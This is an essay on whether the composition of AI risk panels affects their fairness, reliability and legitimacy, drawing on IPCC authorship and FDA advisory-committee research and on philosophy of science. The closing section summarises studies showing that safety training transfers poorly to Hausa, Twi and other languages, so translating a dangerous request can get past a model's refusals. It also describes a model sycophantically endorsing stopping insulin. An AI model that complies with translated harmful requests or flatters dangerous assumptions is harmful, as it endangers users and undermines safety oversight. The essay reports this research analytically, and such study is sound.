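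A real test would need many panels that differed only in makeup. More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN panel, so volunteers shouldn't be hard to find. Researchers could form 20 small panels, ten with members who work in the Global South and ten with members who work elsewhere, all with the same balance of disciplines and employers. Otherwise, if one group had more economists, the researchers might mistake economists' priorities for regional ones. Every panel would get the same mandate, reading list, staff and deadline, and would choose its chair by lot. If nine of the ten Global South panels gave the environment its own heading and only three of the others did, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 50.

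Bengio could also run a rougher version of this test in the next Safety Report by keeping the same scope and appointing several writers from institutions in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. If new dangers then appeared in the chapters they worked on, the change in makeup would be a plausible reason, but so would a year of progress in AI. The advisory panel's comments on each draft probably already contain some useful evidence. If the secretariat published them with the writers' replies, outsiders could see which dangers the nominees of Kenya or Indonesia had asked for and whether the writers added them.

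## What do climate and drug-approval panels show about members' backgrounds and findings?

Researchers have studied two older kinds of expert panel, on drug approval and climate, for long enough to do more than count members by background. They have matched the financial ties of American drug committee members to thousands of recorded votes and found that some ties are associated with more favourable votes. Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) authors agree their texts without recorded votes. Studies of the IPCC have shown whose work its reports cite, but not whether different authors would have reached different conclusions.

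### Who writes the climate reports

The share of IPCC authors working in the Global South rose from 11 per cent for the first assessment, in 1990, to 38 per cent for the sixth, which ended in 2023, according to *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief (Tandon, 2023). For the seventh, the panel picked 664 experts from 3,771 nominees, and 51 per cent of those picked came from developing countries or "economies in transition", mostly former communist states (IPCC, 2025). *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) found that half of the same experts were citizens of Global South countries but only 42 per cent worked in one.

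Half the members of the UN's AI panel are also nationals of Global South countries, but only 25 to 35 per cent work in one, a much wider gap than on the climate panel. Nominations may explain some of the difference. Governments and observer organisations nominate the IPCC's candidates, and a ministry has more reason to choose someone at a national university than someone who left the country 20 years ago. But Adam Standring, a sociologist who has interviewed dozens of IPCC authors, told Tandon that in some countries selection is essentially political and candidates need to be on good terms with the government.

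A country's wealth and language also affect how many authors it has. Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar (2011), in *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why*, counted authors by country in the first four assessments. About three-quarters came from Europe and North America, and 45 per cent of countries had never had an author. In their regression, income per person, population, university education and speaking English all predicted the number of authors. Among developing countries, participation was 2.5 times as high in English-speaking ones. African countries had more authors than their economies and populations would predict, while South American and Asian countries had fewer. Similarly, Africa has few members on the UN's AI panel for its population but many for its research output.

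None of this reveals what the authors think. In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016) looked for clues in the CVs of the people who wrote the 2014 report on ways to cut emissions. They traced where the authors had trained and worked, and who had published with whom. Many authors listed for developing countries had trained in the United States or Britain, according to the STEPS Centre's *Who writes international climate change reports?*, a summary of the research. Only 7 per cent of the authors worked for an international organisation at the time, but many more had previously worked for one, such as the World Bank, which a list of current employers would not show.

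Corbera and colleagues concluded that adding countries may widen the range of viewpoints less than people had assumed. This is plausible, but they measured training and careers rather than viewpoints, and people with doctorates from the same department can disagree widely. The training was less concentrated than the phrase "a few northern universities" suggests. Sixteen per cent of the authors earned their doctorates at six universities, including Tsinghua and Tokyo.

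### Whose research the reports cite

Two members of the same team went on to study influence within the author group. For Hughes and Paterson (2017), in *Narrowing the climate field*, the measure was how often the 2014 report cited each of its own authors. Citations are a rough guide to content, but anyone can check them, and these divided sharply between North and South:

| Authors from | Number | With no work cited | Share |
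|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 178 | 22 | 12% |
| Global South | 101 | 49 | 49% |
| Total | 279 | 71 | 25% |

Southern authors held 36 per cent of the seats but probably received no more than about 19 per cent of the citations to authors' work, the combined figure for the large emerging economies and everywhere else outside the EU and North America. Thirty-eight people, or 14 per cent of the team, accounted for 53 per cent of these citations. Three of the 35 authors who coordinated chapters had no work cited, all of them from the South.

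Hughes and Paterson then identified a core group of 44, made up of everyone cited more than 15 times and the 20 who did most to link the others through joint publications. Thirty-nine were men, 27 were European and 17 were economists. Thirty-two per cent were new to the IPCC, compared with 73 per cent of everyone who wrote that assessment. Thirty-four of the 44 (77 per cent) had worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna, or published with someone who had, compared with about 36 per cent of the whole team.

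Some of this follows from the method, which selected people for being well cited and well connected. It is also unclear how much relevant southern research the report left out. Hughes and Paterson acknowledge that southern authors may have published less, or in languages other than English. To tell whether the report overlooked southern research or had less of it to cite, someone would have to gather all the relevant research and compare how often the report cited northern and southern work of similar quality.

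Their survey of authors gives some idea of how the core group worked. One southern author recalled that the most eminent authors "mainly talked among themselves", and another recalled feeling alone. But only 62 of the 275 people surveyed replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

Citations can also reflect work that authors did after they joined. At the authors' first meeting, in July 2011, the organisers asked chapter teams to look for gaps in the research and consider how to fill them before the 2013 deadline. One author objected that the IPCC shouldn't skew research in this way. The team for the chapter on land use published a joint article in 2013, which the report then cited. The article was the only cited work for four of its 17 authors.

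Hughes and Paterson compared authors' cited work from before and after 2011 to see whether membership changed what people published. The 14 newcomers in the core group had, on average, one more cited publication from after 2011 than from before, while the team as a whole showed no increase. Among 95 moderately cited authors, the number of cited publications fell slightly, but joint work connected them to about 50 per cent more colleagues on average, mainly because a few of them became much better connected. This comparison is better evidence than a single count, but it overstates the effect on the newcomers, because many of them were in the core group only because their citations had grown.

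The practice is easy to defend because gaps in the evidence make a report less useful to governments. But authors then assess work that they or their colleagues wrote to fill those gaps, and experienced members know in advance that they will have the chance to write it. On this evidence, giving southern researchers a second or third term might increase their influence more than bringing in new ones each time, which is what Hughes and Paterson recommend.

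### Fairness in the emissions scenarios

The clearest dispute about content is over scenarios, which are modelled paths for the world's economy, energy use and emissions. *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman, 2024) examined 556 of the scenarios the IPCC assessed for limiting warming to 1.5 or 2°C. In all of them, today's inequalities in income, energy use and emissions persisted in 2050. Developed countries would still burn more fossil fuel per person than developing countries, and would remove less carbon dioxide from the air.

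One defence is that models like these usually calculate the cheapest way to meet a temperature limit, so the results show where cuts would cost least, and governments can decide separately who pays. This defence holds fairly well for the location of cuts and carbon removal. It holds less well for income, because modellers generally choose each region's growth rates before the model calculates the cheapest cuts.

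Researchers who work on the models accept that the models have limitations on equity, though they think better models can reduce the problem. *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures*, a review in IIASA's own archive, sorts these limitations into structural, methodological and epistemological ones (roughly, how the models are built, how researchers use them and whose knowledge goes into them) and proposes a research agenda to improve the models.

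The makeup of the author team is much harder to blame, because IPCC authors assess published scenarios. A team drawn entirely from Africa and South Asia would have faced the same 556, though it might have criticised them more or commissioned others. Authors do have some choice over what to include. The advocacy group Third World Network's *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (2023) objects that the analysis used 1,202 of 2,425 submitted scenarios and that the authors set the criteria. Kanitkar and Jayaraman (2025), in *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures*, also question whether the scenarios are representative. But a scenario can fail such a screening for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as missing data, and the counts don't show whether the rejected scenarios were any fairer. Comparing inequality in the accepted and rejected scenarios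 would directly test the authors' influence.

### Drug advisers' ties and votes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more than 30 committees of outside experts, some of which advise it on whether to approve drugs. Members often vote yes or no on a specific product, and each member's vote goes on the record. Members also declare their financial interests, so researchers can compare the votes of members with and without financial ties who heard the same evidence about the same drug.

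The issue became famous after a 2005 committee meeting on three painkillers suspected of causing heart problems. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56 per cent for members without conflicts. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, checked whether such cases were typical. They read the transcripts of all 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004 and found that at least one member or voting consultant had declared a conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings. Only 76 meetings had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a product, and the researchers analysed the vote on one question from each.

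Excluding the votes of members with a conflict made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and left it the same at four. It wouldn't have changed the outcome of any meeting, so the painkiller vote was an extreme case.

They also estimated how members with conflicts would have voted if their ties had made no difference. In each of 100,000 simulations, a computer randomly assigned each of these members a yes or no, with the same chance of a yes as among the unconflicted members at that meeting. Members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker actually cast 36 votes in favour, compared with a predicted 29.5 (plausible range 23.5 to 34.5).

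This result is strange because a competitor would presumably prefer the drug to fail. Ties to the drug's own maker had no significant effect, though the test could use only 11 meetings. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out the people with the strongest ties to the maker, or that any tie may reflect a generally friendly attitude to industry.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, had far more data: 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. This made it possible to separate members with ties only to the drug's maker (the sponsor) from those with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a favourable vote with those of a member who has no ties. If an untied member is equally likely to vote either way, an odds ratio $r$ implies a probability of $r/(1+r)$,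 which gives the last column here:

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Sponsor only, on its advisory board | 4.97 | 83% |

A yes-or-no count of "industry ties" would have combined these groups. It might also have led a regulator to exclude a researcher who consults for six companies and to give too little attention to one who advises only the sponsor.

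The pattern still doesn't prove that money changed anyone's vote. A company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already like its drug, much as AI safety funders may choose researchers who already share their worries. Advisers with industry ties also tend to have more expertise. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, found that they published more and won more public grants. The paper estimated that ties raise the chance of a vote for the drug, but that removing the ties would have only a small effect.

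Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, are more sceptical still. They found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict, but a negative link under a broader one. After a law in effect excluded members with conflicts, average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose, which Cooper and Golec note is the opposite of what reformers would have expected.

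The newest review, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, covered 18 studies and found mixed evidence that members' financial ties are linked to their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who testify at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Companies can pay for supportive speakers to attend, and the FDA doesn't screen speakers as it screens members, so one would expect a stronger link among speakers.

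Reserving seats for patient and consumer representatives doesn't keep out industry ties either. These representatives rarely have direct ties to companies, but Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined the groups they help to run. At 38 per cent of 234 meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies, and at 11 per cent the donors included the drug's sponsor. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether these ties affected votes. Anyone who wants more civil society seats on AI panels would also have to check who funds the groups involved.

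### What made the tests possible

The drug studies needed individual decisions, declared interests and years of repetition. The climate studies had no individual decisions to work with, but they did have rosters going back to 1990 and a known route of nomination. IPCC's *Fifth Assessment Report (AR5) Authors and Review Editors* (2010), for example, lists authors' names, roles and countries of residence. The AI bodies have some of these things, but none has them all:

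| | Drug committees | Climate panel | AI bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual decisions | Recorded votes | None for authors | The EU panel needs a majority for an alert; the Safety Report's chair settles disputes |
| Declared interests | Disclosed at meetings | Reviewed in confidence | Public for the EU panel, but not for the UN panel as of July 2026 |
| Length of record | Decades | Since 1990 | Since 2024 for the Safety Report and 2026 for the UN and EU panels |
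| Selection | The FDA screens members for conflicts | Governments and observer organisations nominate | Open applications for the UN panel; the chair picks the Safety Report's writers |

The EU panel is the most like a drug committee. If the Commission published how each member voted on alerts, researchers could compare those votes with the members' declarations. Sixty members voting on five alerts a year would produce 300 votes annually, so it would take more than 50 years to match the size of Pham-Kanter's data. The panel also bars employees of AI companies, so researchers could use its votes to study whether grants affect voting, but not whether salaries do. The UN panel includes company employees but has no published votes to compare.

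An AI report also has no obvious equivalent of a sponsor, because the same chapter can help a company or hurt it. Researchers would have to state in advance which findings they expected each tie to favour.

The UN panel could still collect something like votes. Before drafting begins, members could privately rate how much space each danger deserves, and the panel could publish the ratings a few years later. Members should all give their ratings at the same time, because when people vote in turn, later voters can follow earlier ones, which may hide differences between members with and without ties. FDA committees voted aloud in turn until 2007, and *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes their change to simultaneous voting.

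One round of ratings wouldn't settle much, because with seven company employees and 33 other members, the two groups would have to differ by about 40 percentage points on any one danger before chance became an unlikely explanation. Repeating the ratings with each new panel would gradually lower that threshold, provided the questions stayed the same.

The citation test could start now, because it needs only a report's references and its authors' CVs. A researcher could compare how often the UN panel cites its members who work in the Global South and its other members, then check what relevant research each group had already published. Only one of the Safety Report's 33 writers works for an institution in the Global South, so the same test there would have to compare writers from different sectors or disciplines.

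## When is an unrepresentative panel unjust or unreliable?

Suppose a citation test showed that the UN panel hardly ever cites its members who work in the Global South. Critics could say that the panel treats those members unfairly, that its findings are more likely to be wrong, or that much of the world won't accept its findings even if they are right. People often use the same counts to support all three complaints, but each also depends on a claim that no count can establish, and one may be justified when the others aren't.

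### Unfairness to those left out

The complaint about fairness has four steps:

1. Experts from some countries have few seats or none.
2. This is because the people choosing the panel took them less seriously than they deserved, on account of who they are.
3. Taking someone less seriously for that reason wrongs them.
4. So the panel's makeup is unjust.

A list of members supports only the first step. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gives the best-known defence of the third step in *Testimonial Injustice* (2007). She uses that term for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to believe a speaker less than the evidence warrants. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's *To Kill a Mockingbird*, set in Alabama in 1935, where Tom Robinson, a Black man, is accused of rape. His lawyer proves that the attacker led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm is disabled, but the all-white jury still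 can't bring itself to believe him.

Fricker holds that testimonial injustice requires prejudice. In one of her examples, a philosopher looks up a man online, finds him listed under medical sciences and discounts his opinion on ethics, not realizing that he is an ethicist who works in a medical department. Fricker calls this an innocent error, and says that even a careless search would not have made it an injustice. A panel chair who has never heard of an excellent researcher in Nairobi may have made the same sort of mistake. That is a good reason to search harder next time, but it doesn't show prejudice.

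Believing some people too readily may be a bigger problem for panels. Fricker argues that excess credibility rarely wrongs anyone, partly because credibility isn't scarce. But a panel has a limited number of seats. If a chair overrates researchers at Oxford, each one appointed to a team of 33 takes a place from someone else, even if the chair thinks badly of nobody. Other philosophers have argued that flattering stereotypes also do harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* describes Davis's argument that such stereotypes limit people to the contributions others expect of them. A panel that asked its Nigerian member about Africa but never about cyberattacks would be limiting that member in this way.

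Researchers looking for testimonial injustice in AI risk assessment would have to compare how people treat the same words from different speakers. They could give selectors applications that are identical except for the university, which would be Cambridge in some and Makerere, in Kampala, in others. They could also ask independent readers to grade the advisory panel's comments on a draft of the Safety Report without knowing who wrote them. If the report's writers had acted on fewer of the Kenyan nominee's comments than of equally good British ones, prejudice would be a serious possibility.

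Fricker also describes hermeneutical injustice, in which people struggle to explain a harm because society has no shared concept for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, before "sexual harassment" was a familiar term, women found it hard to make sense of what was happening to them at work, let alone complain about it. It is an injustice only if the concept is missing because the group had an unequal part in shaping society's shared ideas. A new technology that leaves everyone short of words doesn't meet that condition.

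Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, gave a possible AI example at the New Delhi summit. According to Digital Watch, she warned that a farming tool with a male voice could increase violence against women in places with high gender inequality. A tester who grades a tool's answers for accuracy and offensive language would have nowhere to record this risk. To show an injustice, critics would need evidence that women had reported such harms, that the people assessing AI had no category for them, and that women like those who reported them had been kept out of writing the categories.

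The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people who mix mainly with one another come to see the world alike. Even without prejudice, they may then fail to understand outsiders who can describe their own problems clearly. Her remedy is to integrate the groups. On this view a panel's roster does provide some evidence, because it can show that the people assessing a risk rarely work with the people exposed to it.

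Critics could also argue that, whatever the panel's credibility, people exposed to a risk have a right to a say in how governments respond. But this is a better argument for giving their governments a vote than for giving a seat to a scientist who serves in a personal capacity.

### Errors that nobody on the panel notices

A panel may treat everyone fairly and still get things wrong because its members are too alike:

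1. Data support a conclusion only with the help of background assumptions.
2. People rarely question an assumption that everyone around them shares.
3. Members with similar backgrounds share more assumptions.
4. So a panel of similar people is more likely to hold on to a false one.

The philosopher Helen Longino defends the first two steps in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*. A correlation between a hormone and a behaviour is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one assumes that hormones drive such processes and aren't just a by-product of them. Similarly, a model's refusal of 98 of 100 dangerous requests in English shows that it is safe for users worldwide only if it refuses as reliably in other languages. A team that works entirely in English could rely on that assumption for years without stating it.

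Longino thinks criticism from varied points of view is the best protection, and sets four conditions for it to work. There must be places to make criticisms, people must respond to them, everyone must be able to appeal to public standards, and participants must have roughly equal intellectual authority. The Safety Report's outside reviews meet the first condition fairly well, but the writers' replies aren't public, and authority is unequal when the chair settles disputes. Appointing writers from more countries would fix neither problem.

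It could still make errors easier to catch. Swapping a few members barely changes a panel's average opinion, but one person may be enough to spot a mistake. If a share $s$ of the available experts would notice a particular false assumption, the chance that a randomly chosen team of 33 includes at least one of them is

$$1-(1-s)^{33}.$$

Suppose one in 20 experts in a worldwide pool would notice it, but only one in 200 in a narrower pool. The chance that at least one team member notices it is then 82 per cent for the worldwide team and 15 per cent for the narrower one. These shares are invented, and whether real pools differ this much depends on the third step, which is the weakest. A Brazilian and a Briton with the same doctorate in machine learning may share every assumption that matters here, while an economist in the next building may share few of them.

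A Finn and a Kenyan who properly run the same test of whether a model gives out instructions for making a nerve agent will get the same result. Many scientists would object to the whole line of argument on these grounds, but nothing in Longino's argument makes the result depend on the tester's nationality.

But somebody has to decide which tests to run. Longino points out that truth can't be the only goal of research, because researchers always seek particular kinds of truth, which depend on their questions and purposes. A report could contain only true sentences about bioweapons and cyberattacks and still leave a minister with a poor idea of which dangers the country faces.

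Values also affect how much evidence is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) sets out Heather Douglas's argument that researchers can't avoid weighing the consequences of being wrong. A simple version of the reasoning says that a panel should list a danger when its probability $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M},$$

where $C_F$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of missing a real danger. If the two costs are equal, the panel should list dangers that are more than 50 per cent likely. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Two members who agree that a danger has a 30 per cent chance of being real can therefore disagree about listing it, and the one who lives where the harm would fall may well want the lower threshold.

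Douglas accepts this role for values but says they must never be a direct reason to believe a claim. Steel and Whyte doubt that this distinction works, because the same decision can come from either kind of motive. The same problem would arise on a panel, where colleagues can't easily tell whether a member who asks for more evidence is being careful or protecting an employer.

Ranking the dangers requires still more value judgements. In the Delphi survey, a financial loss counted as a catastrophe only above $100 billion. Malawi's economy produces far less than that in a year, so an AI failure that wiped out a year of its output wouldn't count unless it also killed a million people. The threshold is reasonable for a global survey, but financial losses in rich countries reach it much more easily than those in poor ones.

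So values do enter risk assessment, even where measurement is neutral. This doesn't mean that nationality reveals a member's values, or that experts should decide which values to apply. A panel could publish its probabilities and let each government decide how much risk to accept. This would work well for dangers the panel had studied, but governments can't weigh a danger that nobody has studied. If a panel's makeup affects its reliability, the effect is probably greatest when the panel chooses which dangers to study.

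### Findings that governments ignore

The third complaint would apply even to a panel that was fair and correct:

1. A report changes policy only where governments accept it.
2. Governments are readier to accept the findings of a body that represents them.
3. Some governments see nobody from their country, or from countries like it, on the panel.
4. So those governments are less likely to act on its findings.

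In an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke distinguishes an expert body's political legitimacy from its scientific credibility. Governments grant legitimacy to a body that responds to their priorities, reflects different national contexts and understands the politics of making policy. Credibility comes from sound methods and the freedom to publish unwelcome evidence. If governments interfere too much, they damage the body's credibility, but if they have no part in its work, they may ignore it.

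Oweke's examples of a good balance are the climate panel and its counterpart for biodiversity, where governments have a formal role in the work. These panels therefore get part of their legitimacy from what governments are allowed to do, and having members from many countries can't replace that.

Having members on an expert body does not guarantee a country's support. The United States declined to back a Safety Report with 11 writers from American organisations, and voted against a UN panel with two American members. Researchers could separately study whether countries without members are more likely to reject a body's work. They could compare how often national AI strategies cite the Safety Report in countries with and without a nominee on its advisory panel, allowing for differences in wealth and progress on AI policy.

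A government may reasonably hesitate to trust a panel of foreigners. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Torsten Wilholt's argument that anyone who relies on a scientific result also relies on the researchers' judgement about which errors would be worse. A health minister in Malawi who can't check the data therefore has good reason to ask whether the panel would weigh those errors the same way. The members' backgrounds might be a rough guide, but published reasons for the panel's choices would be a better one.

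### When resemblance helps

Political theorists have argued for decades about how much can be inferred from the backgrounds of members of parliament. In her 1967 book, the standard critique, Hanna Pitkin thought that treating an assembly as a mirror of the population left "no room" for leadership or creative action. She accepted, however, that members who resemble the public can supply information about the public.

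Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, replies that most of Pitkin's case is against assemblies chosen as a random sample of the public. Hardly anyone proposes choosing parliaments or AI panels that way. The usual proposal is to correct for whatever keeps a group's numbers low, which sacrifices little talent unless the group is under-represented because its members are worse at the job.

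Mansbridge agrees that resemblance guarantees nothing. In the early 1970s New Hampshire had more women in its legislature than any other American state, but most of them didn't see themselves as acting for women. Mansbridge does identify four situations in which resemblance helps. The first is when a history of domination has left a group distrustful, so that its members speak more openly to one of their own. The second is when a group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that parties and candidates haven't yet taken positions on them. The third is when people have doubted a group's ability to govern, and the fourth is when past discrimination has weakened a group's attachment to the political system.

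In 1993, for example, the US Senate was about to renew a design patent for an emblem that included the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, objected and persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes. She had probably never mentioned the subject in her campaign, and without her the renewal would have passed unnoticed.

Many AI risks are uncrystallized in this sense, which favours having members with varied experience. But Mansbridge was writing about elected politicians. She warns that voters can be lulled into thinking that someone who resembles them is looking after their interests, and that danger is surely greater with the UN panel, whose members nobody can vote out.

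The number of seats a group needs depends on what the body does. In Mansbridge's example, one left-handed member may be enough to explain the problem to a committee discussing the design of surgical instruments. When interests conflict and members vote, each group should have influence in proportion to its numbers. AI panels mostly deliberate, so in theory one well-informed member is enough. In practice, Mansbridge argues, a disadvantaged group often needs more, because people are more willing to defend an unpopular view when they have allies, much of the work happens in subcommittees, and no group has only one opinion. On the UN panel, the three or four members who work in Africa can't easily follow all seven domains of the panel's report or speak for 54 countries.

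The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, doubts that people given a seat to speak for a group are typical of it. Táíwò, a professor whose parents came to the United States from Nigeria as skilled workers, compares the roughly 112,000 Nigerian-Americans with advanced degrees to the 82 million Nigerians living on less than a dollar a day. The advantages that get someone into an influential room often set that person apart from the people outside it. Deferring to such people can lead to "elite capture", in which a group's most privileged members control its agenda.

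This applies to the UN panel members who emigrated and to a professor in Pretoria. It applies in rich countries too, since a professor in Cambridge may know very little about an English warehouse worker managed by an algorithm. Táíwò's warning is therefore a poor reason to leave Africans off a panel, and he grants that listening to the less typical person is often better than what came before. He mainly advises building new institutions.

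His example is Flint, Michigan, which changed its water supply in 2014. Residents soon complained that the water was discoloured and smelled bad, but the state's environmental agency insisted that it was safe. The official who oversaw the change was Black, like many of the people it poisoned, so sharing a race with the official did not protect them. Residents handed out sampling kits and worked with scientists whose laboratories could test for lead, and together they proved that the agency's report was wrong.

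### Safety in Hausa and Twi

Developers do most of their safety training in English, which leaves people who use AI in other languages less well protected. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested how well that training carries over to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. The researchers translated harmful requests literally, also wrote versions adapted to local culture, and measured the models' internal signal that accompanies a refusal. In most combinations of model and language, less than 10 per cent of the English signal remained. The models seemed to represent the meaning of the requests but not link it to refusal. A weak signal doesn't necessarily lead to a harmful answer, but it is a good reason to expect more of them.

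Safety tests can easily miss the problem. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined about 20 datasets and found that their advertised totals often overstate how well they cover individual languages. A dataset that advertises 14 languages and 20,000 examples may have only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of them, checked by a single person. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, reports that translated English tests also miss harms rooted in local culture. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that existing tests mostly check whether a model refuses a request, so they don't catch a model that goes along with a dangerous assumption, for example by recommending herbs to a user who asks which ones to take after giving up insulin.

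There is little sign of testimonial injustice here. Researchers have published the evidence, the UN panel printed the Tigrinya mistranslation, and AI companies agreed in New Delhi to develop multilingual tests. The case for hermeneutical injustice is somewhat stronger, because translated tests keep English speakers' categories of harm. To make that case, critics would still have to find harms that Hausa speakers described but testers could not classify.

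The complaint about reliability fits much better. A model may refuse dangerous requests in English but comply with them in Hausa. Any competent team could discover this, but only if someone thought to test Hausa. A health ministry in northern Nigeria would be right to distrust a safety rating based on tests in English, whoever sat on the panel that endorsed it.

A more representative panel might have filed the problem under a different heading, though it wasn't needed to discover it. People anywhere can get around a model's filters by translating a dangerous request into a less-used language. A panel that files this under malicious use will see a loophole, which a developer could close by making the model refuse every sensitive question in Hausa. That would protect people in London from attackers but leave a pregnant woman in Kano without medical advice. If the panel files it under human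 rights, the developer has to make the model both safe and useful in Hausa. A member who speaks Hausa has an obvious reason to insist on this, and perhaps to accept thinner evidence, since few good tests exist.

No panel could cover every language this way. Africa alone has more than 2,000, and Digital Watch reports that Masakhane is working on 50. Nationality is also a poor guide to language, since a Nigerian member may speak Yoruba but not Hausa. Even a panel that understood the problem could not make developers spend money on it. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant told the New Delhi meeting that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

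The approach that worked in Flint may suit this problem better than adding seats to the panel. Speakers of each language could write the test prompts, scientists could run them on the models, and the panel could be required to publish a response to the results. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI could supply some of the tests. Requiring a response would probably help Hausa speakers more than adding one more professor to the panel, though a member who read Hausa would notice a bad response sooner.
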